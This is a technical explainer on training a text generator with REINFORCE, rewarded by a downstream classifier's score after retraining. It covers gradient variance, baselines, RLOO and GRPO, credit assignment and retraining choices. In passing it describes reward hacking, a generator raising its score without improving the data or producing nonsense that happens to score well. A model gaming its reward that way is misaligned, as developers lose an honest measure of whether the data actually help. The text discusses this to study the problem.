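# Training a text generator with REINFORCE on a downstream classifier's performance: reward, diversity and reward hacking

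## The training loop and its origins

A text classifier learns from labelled examples, and for many tasks only a few dozen exist. A language model can write additional examples, called synthetic data, for the classifier to train on. Usually the language model receives no feedback on whether its examples helped, so it would keep writing the same kind either way. Reinforcement learning can provide that feedback. In these methods, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Here the action is writing training examples, and the reward is the classifier's score after training on them.

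The generator is the language model that writes the examples and is updated by reinforcement learning. The task model, usually a classifier, trains on those examples. The scheme is attractive because the reward measures what the developer wants, a better task model. But each reward requires a training run, and the generator can learn to raise the score without improving the data, which researchers call reward hacking.

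### One round of the loop

Suppose a company is building a travel assistant and needs a classifier that sorts each incoming sentence by intent. There are five intents (book a flight, change a date, cancel a booking, ask about baggage, request a refund) and 50 labelled sentences, ten for each. The developers keep 30 of them as seed data, real examples that start the generator and fill out the training set. They score the classifier on the other 20, the reward set. They also have a test set of real sentences from elsewhere, which they use only for the final measurement.

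In each round, the generator writes, say, 200 sentences, 40 for each intent. The prompt names the intent, which becomes the sentence's label, although the sentence may not fit it. The developers then train a new classifier on these 200 sentences and the 30 real ones, and test it on the reward set. If it classifies 14 of the set's 20 sentences correctly, the reward is 0.70. The developers subtract a baseline, the average reward from recent rounds, to see whether the batch was better or worse than usual. If the baseline is 0.65, the result is 0.05 above average, so the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make those 200 sentences slightly more probable. The developers then discard the classifier and start the next round.

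All 200 sentences share the one number, a dataset-level reward, including the mislabelled and the useless ones. In the notation of Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big],$$

where $D$ is a dataset drawn from the generator $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole procedure that trains a task model on it, and $\Phi$ is the resulting model's score.

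In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary), and the situation is the prompt plus the tokens already written. The probability of the whole text is the product of its token probabilities. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the text's log-probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6.

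Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In the travel case the developers would first fine-tune the generator on the 30 seed sentences, so that reinforcement learning starts from plausible travel talk. Entropy measures how widely the generator spreads its choices, as the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the texts $x$ it produces. A generator that always writes the same sentence has an entropy of zero, and one that picks evenly among eight sentences has an entropy of three bits. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

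$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are identical. Developers often subtract it from the reward, as a KL penalty, to keep a generator close to the model it started from.

### Why the score cannot flow back through the text

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to work backward from the error through each operation and find how a small change in each weight would change the error. In this training loop, backpropagation would have to go from the classifier's score back through the classifier's training steps to the sentences it trained on, and then into the generator.

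It breaks at the sentences. The generator's probabilities are smooth functions of its weights: "flight" might have a probability of 0.41 as the next token and "ticket" 0.32. But the generator then draws one token. If a tiny change in the weights lifts "flight" to 0.42, the sentence either stays exactly as it was or changes by a whole word. With an image, the gradient can ask for a slightly darker pixel. As Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, explained, the same request makes little sense for text, because a limited vocabulary probably holds no token that corresponds to a slight change of the current one. (Accuracy has steps of its own, since the classifier gets 14 sentences right or 15, but there a smooth loss can stand in.)

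There are two common ways round the obstacle, and de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, describe the choice between them as a trade. Continuous relaxations such as the Gumbel-Softmax trick replace the hard draw with a smooth approximation. Their gradient estimates vary less from sample to sample but are biased, that is, wrong on average. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, is right on average and much noisier. It rests on the identity

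$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains the derivative of the log-probability, which is smooth, but not the derivative of the reward $R$. An algorithm can therefore sample some texts, get their rewards, and adjust the weights to make each text more probable in proportion to its reward. The reward can come from anything that returns a number, including a complete training run.

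### Other rewards for generated text

That generality can cause confusion, because researchers have used reinforcement learning to generate text with rewards that measure quite different things. Much of the early work based the reward on a classifier's score for the sample. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a discriminator, which is a classifier that learns to tell real samples from generated ones, and a generator that learns to produce samples the discriminator classifies as real. SeqGAN uses the discriminator's estimated probability that a finished text is real as the reward for a REINFORCE update. To score tokens in the middle of a text, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete the same opening several times and averaged the discriminator's estimates for the completions. *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) blanks out parts of a text, has the generator fill the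 gaps, and rewards each inserted token with the logarithm of the discriminator's estimated probability that it is real. Fedus and colleagues found that a learned baseline cut the variance of their gradient estimates by an order of magnitude.

In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues noted that existing text GANs began as ordinary language models, stayed close to that starting point, and did not improve on it. Their own ScratchGAN was trained from scratch and performed comparably to an ordinary language model on measures of quality and diversity. But its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, was 154 on a news dataset, compared with 42 for the ordinary model.

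For the present subject it matters more where a reward for realism leads. Suppose the reward for a text $x$ is $p^*(x)/p_\theta(x)$, its probability in real data divided by its probability under the generator. An ideal discriminator's estimate determines this ratio. As the same paper shows, the REINFORCE gradient then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

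which is the gradient of ordinary language-model training on real text. A reward of this kind amounts to imitation. *Knowledge-Grounded Conversational Data Augmentation with Generative Conversational Networks* (2022), which applied the loop to chatbots, contrasts GANs on this ground with generators that follow an external reward, and infers that the latter can generalise better. The inference is loose. A generator that need not imitate real data is also free to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

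A developer can also write the reward by hand. *Data Boost* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) built a keyword lexicon for each class from the labelled data. It scored each word by the geometric mean of two fractions: the share of the word's occurrences that fall in the class, and the share of the class's words that it accounts for. The lexicon kept the top 500 words (1,000 for one task). As GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated a sentence, the method rewarded the next token for its closeness to the lexicon and subtracted a KL penalty for departing from the unmodified GPT-2's predictions. The updates changed GPT-2's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes while generating text, but not its weights.

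Data Boost helped most where data were scarcest. With 1% of a dataset of offensive tweets for training, it raised a BERT classifier's macro-F1 from 0.389 to 0.513. Macro-F1 balances false alarms against misses and averages over classes. Liu and colleagues measured this gain afterwards and did not use it in the reward. They also replaced real tweets with generated ones while keeping the training set the same size. Replacing half of them lowered F1 on the same task by 0.028 and replacing three quarters lowered it by 0.060, so generated tweets were usable but inferior substitutes for real ones.

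In the travel example, these rewards can score two candidates for the cancellation intent differently: "I want to cancel my booking" and "something came up, so we won't be needing the room". A discriminator might rate both as real, while a keyword lexicon would favour the first because it contains "cancel" and "booking". If the seed data already contain several sentences like the first, adding it will hardly change the classifier, but the second could teach the classifier to recognise a cancellation that lacks the usual words. Whether it does depends on the classifier and the rest of the training data. The only direct way to find out is to train on the sentence and measure the improvement, which is the reward that defines the loop.

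### Simulators and synthetic images

An early version of the loop comes from computer vision. Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018), in *Learning to Simulate*, wanted to train vision models on rendered traffic scenes and had to decide which scenes to render. Earlier work had tried to match real streets as closely as possible or had rendered large numbers of random scenes. They looked instead for the simulator settings $\psi$ that would leave a trained model with the smallest loss on real validation data:

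$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}}\mathcal{L}\big(y,h(x;\theta^*(\psi))\big),\qquad \theta^*(\psi)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_\psi}\mathcal{L}\big(y,h(x;\theta)\big).$$

The right-hand problem trains the task model $h$ on the simulated dataset $D_\psi$, and the left-hand problem chooses $\psi$ by how that model fares on real examples. A rendering engine offers no derivatives, so they turned to REINFORCE. Their policy was a Gaussian distribution over simulator settings with a fixed variance and a learned mean $\omega$. Each round drew $K$ settings, rendered a dataset from each, trained $K$ task models, and moved $\omega$ along

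$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(\psi_k)\,\big(R(\psi_k)-b\big),$$

with validation accuracy as the reward $R$ and a moving average of past rewards as the baseline $b$.

In a toy problem with two classes, each real class consisted of three clusters of points, while the simulator could draw only two. The simulated data looked clearly different from the real data, but a classifier trained on them reached an accuracy of 0.996, compared with 0.995 with the true settings, so the simulated data evidently did not have to resemble the real data. In a car-counting task, training the task model for a single pass over the data was enough to produce a useful reward, though Ruiz and colleagues cautioned that harder tasks might need more.

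The test on real photographs used KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and measured how well the predicted outlines of cars overlapped with the true ones. Simulated images gave an overlap of 0.579 with learned settings, 0.480 with random settings and 0.407 with settings found by random search, while 982 annotated real images gave 0.778. The learned settings clearly beat the other simulated options, though with only one figure per method, and remained far behind real data. The policy had to choose only about twenty numbers, which described the mix of cars, houses, road lengths and weather, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

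*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) kept the goal but dropped reinforcement learning. Its generator turned random noise and a label into an image. Pixel values vary smoothly, so the score has a derivative with respect to the generator's weights. A task model trained on the images for a fixed number of steps, 32 in one experiment. The algorithm then computed the task model's loss on real images and backpropagated through all those steps into the generator. Each round used a new task model with a different architecture and fresh weights, which kept the generator from tailoring its images to one network. Training kept diverging as the number of steps grew, until Such and colleagues normalised the weights of both the generator and the task model.

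On handwritten digits, 32 training steps on generated images produced more accurate models than 32 steps on real ones. The researchers did not expect that lead to survive unlimited training on real data, since the advantage was that models could learn in fewer steps. The generated digits were recognisable but unrealistic. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, the generated images were unrecognisable but still trained models effectively. A reward that consists only of the trained model's score does not favour examples that people can understand, whether they are images or sentences.

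Discrete tokens block this route for text, at least without a relaxation, so work on language turned to policy gradients. By 2021 Papangelis and colleagues, in *Generative Conversational Networks*, were using an intent classifier as the task model, much as in the travel example. In 2025 and 2026 the task model has often been another language model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) rewards the fine-tuning data a model writes for itself by the model's performance after the update. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a teacher model by a student copy's measured gain on hard mathematics problems. Other current work looks for signals that take less compute than a full training run per reward. Thrush and colleagues and *Optimsyn* (2026) estimate the influence of single examples on the task model. *Epiplexity Guided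 Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) rewards a learner's progress on its past synthetic data, and *Ask to Distill* (2026) scores generated questions with a frozen student and teacher.

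## The REINFORCE gradient when one score covers a whole dataset

These signals need less compute than the full loop, which uses one score from a compute-intensive training run to guide the update for every sentence in the batch. The REINFORCE gradient estimate is still correct on average, but a single estimate can be almost pure noise. The number of training runs needed to average out that noise depends heavily on the baseline and on how the method assigns credit.

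### Deriving the update

Let $D=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the generated dataset, and write $R(D)$ for the trained task model's score, $\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))$ in the earlier notation. The expected score is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_D \pi_\theta(D)\,R(D),$$

a sum over every dataset the generator could write. The weights $\theta$ enter only through the probability $\pi_\theta(D)$, because a given set of 200 sentences trains the same classifier whichever weights produced it. Differentiation therefore leaves $R$ alone:

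$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_D R(D)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(D).$$

Nobody can add up this sum. Sampling datasets does not estimate it directly either, since the probabilities that would weight its terms have gone. The chain rule brings them back. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi$ equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the sum becomes an average again. This is the REINFORCE identity, with a whole dataset as the sample:

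$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(D)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(D)\big].$$

If the generator writes its examples independently, the probability of the dataset is the product of the examples' probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(D)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i)\Big].$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i)$ is the direction to move the generator's weights $\theta$ to make example $x_i$ more probable. The algorithm samples a dataset, adds up these directions and multiplies the total by the score. Two classifiers trained on the same dataset rarely get the same score, because their initial weights and the data order are random. This randomness does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not change the average gradient estimate.

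Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score adds the term $-b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(D)\big]$ to the gradient. The same substitution in reverse shows that it is zero:

$$b\sum_D\pi_\theta(D)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(D)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_D\pi_\theta(D)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so making some datasets more probable makes others less probable by the same total. The argument needs $b$ to be independent of the dataset it applies to. An average of earlier rewards meets that condition. The working update is then

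$$\hat g=\big(R(D)-b\big)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i),$$

where $R(D)-b$ is the advantage, the amount by which this dataset beat expectations.

The log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies every token's term in the gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe this problem for a single text with one reward at the end, where the decisive step of an argument gets as much credit as the filler around it. A dataset-level reward extends the problem to many texts. In the travel example, one score covers 200 sentences, or about 2,000 tokens at ten tokens each. *CASI* (2026), which trains a model to write sets of search queries, confirms that giving each member the set's score is a valid estimator, but notes that the score reflects only the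 outcome of the set the model happened to draw. In the travel example, the developers learn that the batch led to 70% accuracy, but not what the accuracy would have been without the seventeenth sentence.

### A generator with a single weight

Suppose the generator has one weight, a logit $\theta$, which sets the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ that an example is useful. Currently $\theta=0$, so $p=0.5$. The generator writes 100 examples, and each useful one adds 0.05 percentage points to the classifier's accuracy. Mean accuracy is 80%, and noise from retraining the classifier has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

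Let $S$ be the number of useful examples minus the expected 50. Its variance is $100\times0.5\times0.5=25$, so its standard deviation is 5. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p=0.5$ for a useful example and $-p=-0.5$ for a useless one, and these add up to exactly $S$ over the dataset. With $u$ for the retraining noise, the measured accuracy is

$$R=80+0.05\,S+u.$$

In this case the true gradient is easy to find. Expected accuracy is $77.5+5p$, and $p$ rises by $p(1-p)=0.25$ per unit of $\theta$, which gives $5\times0.25=1.25$. With the mean as baseline, the REINFORCE estimate is

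$$\hat g=(R-80)\,S=0.05\,S^2+u\,S.$$

Its mean is $0.05\times25=1.25$, as it should be. The first term contributes $0.05^2\times1{,}237.5\approx3.1$ to the variance, where 1,237.5 is the variance of $S^2$ for 100 fair coin flips, and the second contributes $1\times25=25$. The total variance is 28.1, so the standard deviation is 5.3, more than four times the gradient.

Averaging $N$ independent estimates divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt N$, which gives the standard error. For the mean of 1.25 to lie two standard errors from zero, the developers need

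$$N=\left(\frac{2\times5.3}{1.25}\right)^2\approx72$$

retrainings. They do not have to collect all 72 before moving, since many small noisy steps average out in much the same way. But they pay for the information one way or the other, and a single update from a single retraining points in the wrong direction a large part of the time.

Without a baseline the estimate is $R\,S$, and the constant 80 adds $80^2\times25=160{,}000$ to the variance. The standard deviation rises to 400, and the same calculation gives $(2\times400/1.25)^2$, or about 410,000 retrainings. Two datasets show why, ignoring retraining noise. A dataset with 55 useful examples reaches 80.25% and yields $80.25\times5=401.25$. A dataset with 45 useful examples reaches 79.75% and yields $79.75\times(-5)=-398.75$. Their average, 1.25, is correct, but it is what remains after two much larger numbers nearly cancel. With the baseline,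 the first dataset yields $0.25\times5$ and the second $(-0.25)\times(-5)$, both equal to 1.25.

Now suppose that each example came with its own exact reward, centred on zero: 0.025 for a useful one and −0.025 for a useless one. Multiplying each reward by that example's own derivative gives $0.025\times0.5=0.0125$ in both cases. The 100 products sum to 1.25 for every possible dataset, so one dataset suffices. (If the rewards are exact but not centred, 0.05 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.125, and one dataset is still enough.)

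Only part of this gain comes from assuming there is no retraining noise. Without that noise, the dataset-level estimate with a baseline still has a variance of 3.1 and needs about eight datasets. This variance arises because the shared reward multiplies each of the 100 contributions by each of the 100 derivatives. In 9,900 of the 10,000 resulting products, one example gets credit for another's contribution, and these products average zero, so they add only noise.

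The separation is this clean only because contributions in the toy case are additive, whereas real examples interact. The classifier learns less from the second of two near-identical cancellation sentences than from the first, and the appendix of *CASI* gives cases from retrieval in which a member's value turns negative because of the other members of its set. An exact per-example reward therefore has to be something like the effect of a small change in that example's weight, given all the others. Thrush and colleagues compute these rewards with metagradients. They judge that the dataset-level alternative could in principle take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model.

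Larger datasets make the problem worse if the total benefit stays the same. If the same 5 points of possible improvement are spread over 1,000 examples, at 0.005 points each, the true gradient is still 1.25, but the variance rises to 253 and the number of retrainings required rises from 72 to about 650. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair program code, derives the equivalent result for one long text, where variance grows in proportion to length if the whole sequence gets a single reward. If only 20 tokens of a 100-token patch are edits, assigning credit perfectly to those 20 would cut the variance fivefold. For ranking systems that first pick a set of candidates, *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking* (2026) claims that sample requirements grow exponentially with the size of the set. The growth in the additive toy case is only linear.

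Thrush and colleagues tested plain dataset-level rewards on real language models. The generator rephrased English Wikipedia articles, and the reward was the task model's performance on text in another language. Each of the 120 steps scored four datasets of 256 texts, for 480 scores in all. They tuned the learning rate for this comparison, yet the generator never reliably switched to the target language. A model trained on 10 million tokens of its German-task output had a perplexity of 132 on German text, compared with 134 before any such training and 64 when the generator was trained with per-example metagradient rewards. The task model started from fixed pretrained weights and took a single training step per reward, so random initialisation can't explain the failure. More likely causes are that each score was shared across 256 texts and that German output was rare at the start, so the four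 datasets differed little.

### What PPO changes

Developers rarely run REINFORCE in its plain form on language models. For years the standard choice for training on human preferences was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adds two things. One is a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from a partly written text and so supplies a different baseline at each token. The other is a way of taking several update steps from the same sampled texts. After the first step the generator has changed, and the samples no longer come from its current distribution. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of new to old token probabilities, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, where $y_t$ is the token and $s_t$ the text before it. It then maximises

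$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and clipping confines the ratio to a band around 1. Once a token's probability has moved past the edge of the band in the direction the advantage favours, the gradient for that token is zero and the algorithm stops pushing.

Reusing samples gets more updates from each reward, which takes a training run to compute, but the extra steps add no information about which sentences helped. Strictly, the correction for a dataset-level reward should use the probability ratio of the whole dataset. If each of 2,000 tokens became 1% more probable, that ratio would be $1.01^{2000}$, or about 400 million. PPO uses a practical approximation that ignores this and treats the change as 2,000 separate, harmless ratios of 1.01. The critic would also be hard to train, because it would have to learn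 from a handful of retrainings to predict how a half-written dataset will turn out.

PPO's additions to REINFORCE may not be worth using even when each text has its own reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared the algorithms on summarising and dialogue, using a reward model to score each text and GPT-4 as the final judge. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. PPO can also accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, but the setting with no bias and the highest variance produced the most reward. On summaries, REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline won 70.7% of comparisons with the reference texts, and PPO won 67.6%.

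Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the strong starting point. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the gradient varies less than earlier work on reinforcement learning suggested it would. That argument applies only to the variance from sampling text. Retraining noise accounts for 25 of the 28.1 units of variance in the toy case, and a well-trained generator does not reduce it.

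### Leave-one-out baselines and GRPO

The algorithm that did best in their experiments was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), at 77.9% on summaries with four samples per prompt. It draws $K$ samples at once and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as the baseline for each. Applied to whole datasets, it trains $K$ task models per step and computes

$$\hat g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(D_k).$$

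The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out a sample's own reward makes the baseline independent of that sample, which keeps the gradient unbiased. A moving average is also independent of the sample, but it lags behind as the generator improves, while RLOO's baseline is always current.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, also compares samples within a group. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

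$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

The full objective, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets it out, keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty, but it has no critic. For four datasets whose task models reach 79% to 82%, the advantages come out as follows:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Moving average of 80 as baseline | RLOO | GRPO |
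|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| B | 80 | 0.00 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| C | 79 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.34 |
| D | 82 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 |

The RLOO and GRPO columns are proportional. Including a sample's own reward in the mean shrinks every advantage by the factor $(K-1)/K$, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. This equivalence appears in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025). Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. It makes the update size independent of the reward's scale, so developers don't need to retune when they switch from accuracy to another measure. It also hides how much the datasets differed. If four equally good datasets score 80.0, 80.1, 79.9 and 80.2 by luck, GRPO gives them the same four values in some order, and the update is as large as if the scores had been several points apart.

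A small group makes a noisy baseline. In the toy case, RLOO needs about 144 retrainings with groups of two, about 96 with groups of four, and about 77 with groups of sixteen, compared with 72 if the true mean is known. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this convergence in general by comparing GRPO-type estimators with REINFORCE without a baseline and with an oracle that has the right baseline. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds on it with a formula for the best group size under a fixed number of samples. That size is usually a compromise, because larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. When the sample is a whole dataset and every step poses the same task, there are no other prompts to cover, so larger groups give better estimates but leave room for fewer updates.

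### When the group shares one reward

GRPO was designed for several answers to one prompt, each with its own reward, and software for it usually forms groups by prompt. In the travel example, that puts the 40 cancellation sentences from one round in one group. All 40 have the reward 0.70, so each reward's difference from the mean is zero, and so is each advantage. (The standard deviation is zero too; implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) The training run therefore leaves the generator unchanged, and the same happens if the classifier reaches 0.95 or 0.20.

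Mishra and colleagues and *F-GRPO* (2026) both point out the same effect in training on math problems, where a problem contributes no gradient if every attempt solves it or none does. This affects some prompts in that setting, but a dataset-level reward with the wrong grouping removes the gradient for every prompt in every round.

A leave-one-out baseline inside the dataset fails too, since the average reward of the other 199 sentences is the same 0.70. Even if the averages differed, it would break the condition for an unbiased baseline. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) shows for a related method that leave-one-out is valid only if the other samples' rewards do not depend on the sample in question, and here every reward depends on every sentence. *Poly-EPO* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for "set reinforcement learning", in which one reward covers a group of answers. It rules out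 leave-one-out estimators within a set and subtracts a baseline defined for the whole set.

The remedy is to treat the dataset as the sample and compare datasets with one another. In their dataset-level comparison, Thrush and colleagues pooled the texts from all four datasets of a step into one group when computing advantages, because otherwise the calculation would "render the rewards useless". A developer who can generate only one dataset per step can compare it with earlier rounds instead. *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) standardised rewards by their running mean and standard deviation and found that this stabilised learning. In that paper, a fixed question-answering model rewarded each question separately, but running statistics preserve a reward shared by a whole dataset just as well.

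*SPIRAL* (2026) recovers some individual credit from rewards given to whole sets. It draws a pool of answers, forms many overlapping sets from the pool, and credits each answer with the average value of the sets it belongs to. Applied to training data, this would give a higher reward to sentences that appear more often in the better datasets. But each dataset would still need its own training run, so overlapping them would reduce only the amount of text to generate, which takes less compute than retraining.

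### Sources of noise and their remedies

A dataset-level estimate varies for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The first source of variation is the sampled text, since the generator may by chance write 55 useful examples in one round and 45 in the next. A baseline removes the largest part of this variance, which the constant 80 inflates, and per-example rewards then keep examples from being credited for one another's effects. Averaging over more datasets also reduces this variance.

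Retraining noise comes from the task model's random initial weights and the order of its training data. A baseline does not reduce it, so the 25 units from $uS$ remain. When training takes most of the compute, it is better to train one task model on each of many datasets than to train several on each dataset and average their scores. Each new dataset averages out the retraining noise equally well and also averages over the sampled text. In the toy case, five retrainings per dataset would require about 104 retrainings in total instead of 72. Repeated training on one dataset makes sense only when producing the text takes a lot of compute.

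A developer could also give all $K$ task models in a step the same initial weights and, as far as possible, the same data order. Subtracting the group mean then cancels any effect of the initialisation that is shared by all $K$ scores. If the whole effect cancelled, the toy case would return to about eight datasets, but how much cancels in practice depends on the task model. The shared initialisation should change from step to step, for the same reason that Such and colleagues used a new network each round.

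Published measurements of retraining noise in such loops are scarce. Ruiz and colleagues repeated their car-counting experiment with three random seeds and reached the same reward each time. They also tried 20 to 200 images per round and found 20 enough to reach good simulator settings. These results are encouraging, but the log-probability in their gradient covered only the twenty or so simulator settings, so adding images did not add crossed credit, whereas adding sentences does when a language model chooses each one separately.

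The last source of noise is the reward set. If the true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on 20 randomly chosen sentences has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/20}$, or 8.9 points, far above the retraining noise of 1 point. Drawing 20 new sentences for each retraining would raise the requirement in the toy case from 72 to about 5,200, while drawing 1,600 would raise it only to 136. Scoring all datasets in a step on the same sentences removes much of this noise, because an unusually hard draw lowers every score.

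The travel company has only 20 sentences to spare and would use the same ones in every round. The scores then no longer change because of a new draw, but they are coarse, because one sentence is worth 5 points, a hundred times the effect of a useful example. The gradient also has a systematic error, because it points towards data that help with those 20 sentences, which is not quite the direction that helps with travel requests in general. The same error enters every reward, so averaging over more retrainings does not remove it, and only a larger reward set reduces it.

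## Retraining the task model to obtain the reward

For each retraining, the developers must choose the task model's starting weights, how long to train it, how much real data to include and what to measure at the end. These choices determine how much compute the retraining takes and which generated data receive a high reward.

### Setting up one retraining

The task model can start afresh in each round or continue with its weights from the last one. With a fresh start, the score depends only on the current dataset, any real data mixed into it, and retraining noise. A continued model has trained on more data and usually scores higher, but its score partly reflects earlier batches. If the travel classifier learned to recognise refund requests in round 3 and keeps its weights, the generator can stop writing refund sentences in round 4 and lose little reward.

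Ruiz and colleagues tried both versions on their car-counting task. They used fresh models to compute the reward and kept another model's weights from round to round only for comparison. The continued model became clearly more accurate than the fresh ones. It also beat a continued model trained only on scenes from the policy's final settings, and they attributed this to the greater variety of scenes produced while the settings were still changing. A developer could likewise use fresh classifiers for the reward and train the final classifier on sentences from several stages of the generator's training.

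Sundaram and colleagues combine the two approaches. They reset their task model, a language model learning mathematics, to the same starting weights after each dataset. When the reward averages more than 0.01 over three steps, they promote the version trained on the best dataset to be the new starting point. Rewards stay comparable between promotions, and after each one the generator has to produce problems that help a stronger model. Their runs had at most four promotions.

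The length of training also affects the reward. Sundaram and colleagues stop after ten update steps of eight problems each. Short runs save compute, but they favor data that improve the model quickly. The sentences that help a classifier most in its first hundred steps may not help it most after five thousand.

At the end of the run the developers can measure accuracy or loss. Accuracy is what they want to raise, but on 20 reward sentences it changes only in steps of five percentage points. Suppose the classifier's probability for the correct intent of one sentence rises from 0.40 to 0.45 while a wrong intent stays at 0.50. Accuracy does not change, but the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$ of the correct answer, falls from 0.92 to 0.80. Loss therefore reflects smaller improvements, but one sentence can dominate it. A correct answer with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9, more than thirteen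 sentences at 0.6 combined, and the sentence may be mislabelled in the reward set.

The reward can also be the gain over a model trained without the new data. If the travel classifier reaches 0.62 on seed data alone and 0.70 with the generated sentences, the developers can tell from the gain of 0.08 that the sentences help, which they couldn't tell from 0.70 alone. Subtracting the earlier score often makes no difference to the gradient. Sundaram and colleagues subtract the starting model's accuracy on the same reward questions, but all datasets in a step share that model and those questions, so the leave-one-out baseline would cancel the subtracted amount. They need the gain to decide on promotions. Subtraction does help the gradient when the baseline is a moving average and each round draws new reward questions, because harder questions lower both scores and so affect the gain less.

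The last choice is how much real data to mix in. Without the 30 seed sentences, the travel generator has to cover all five intents itself, and a batch with no refund sentences could reduce accuracy by a fifth. The reward then gives a strong signal for covering every intent, which the seed sentences would have done anyway. With the seed sentences included, the reward measures what the generated data add to the real data, which is usually the purpose. But the more real data the classifier is trained on, the less any generated batch can change its score.

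The reward signal can be very small, as an image experiment shows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models for Compact Support Sets*, Schiavone and Li (2024) trained an agent to compose prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. After every ten images, they trained a classifier on the real data plus all images generated so far. The reward was the change in validation accuracy minus the change in the entropy of the classifier's predictions. They intended the entropy term to favour weak classes, but lower entropy only means more confident predictions, right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, each reward measured the effect of adding ten images to a training set with some 48,000 real ones, which is hard to distinguish from retraining noise. The finished sets of 400 images beat 400 images from random prompts by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points across two datasets and five networks. Schiavone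 and Li report one figure per network and no spread over repeated runs, so differences this small are weak evidence.

### What the retrainings cost

The compute for the whole loop is roughly

$$C = U\times K\times c,$$

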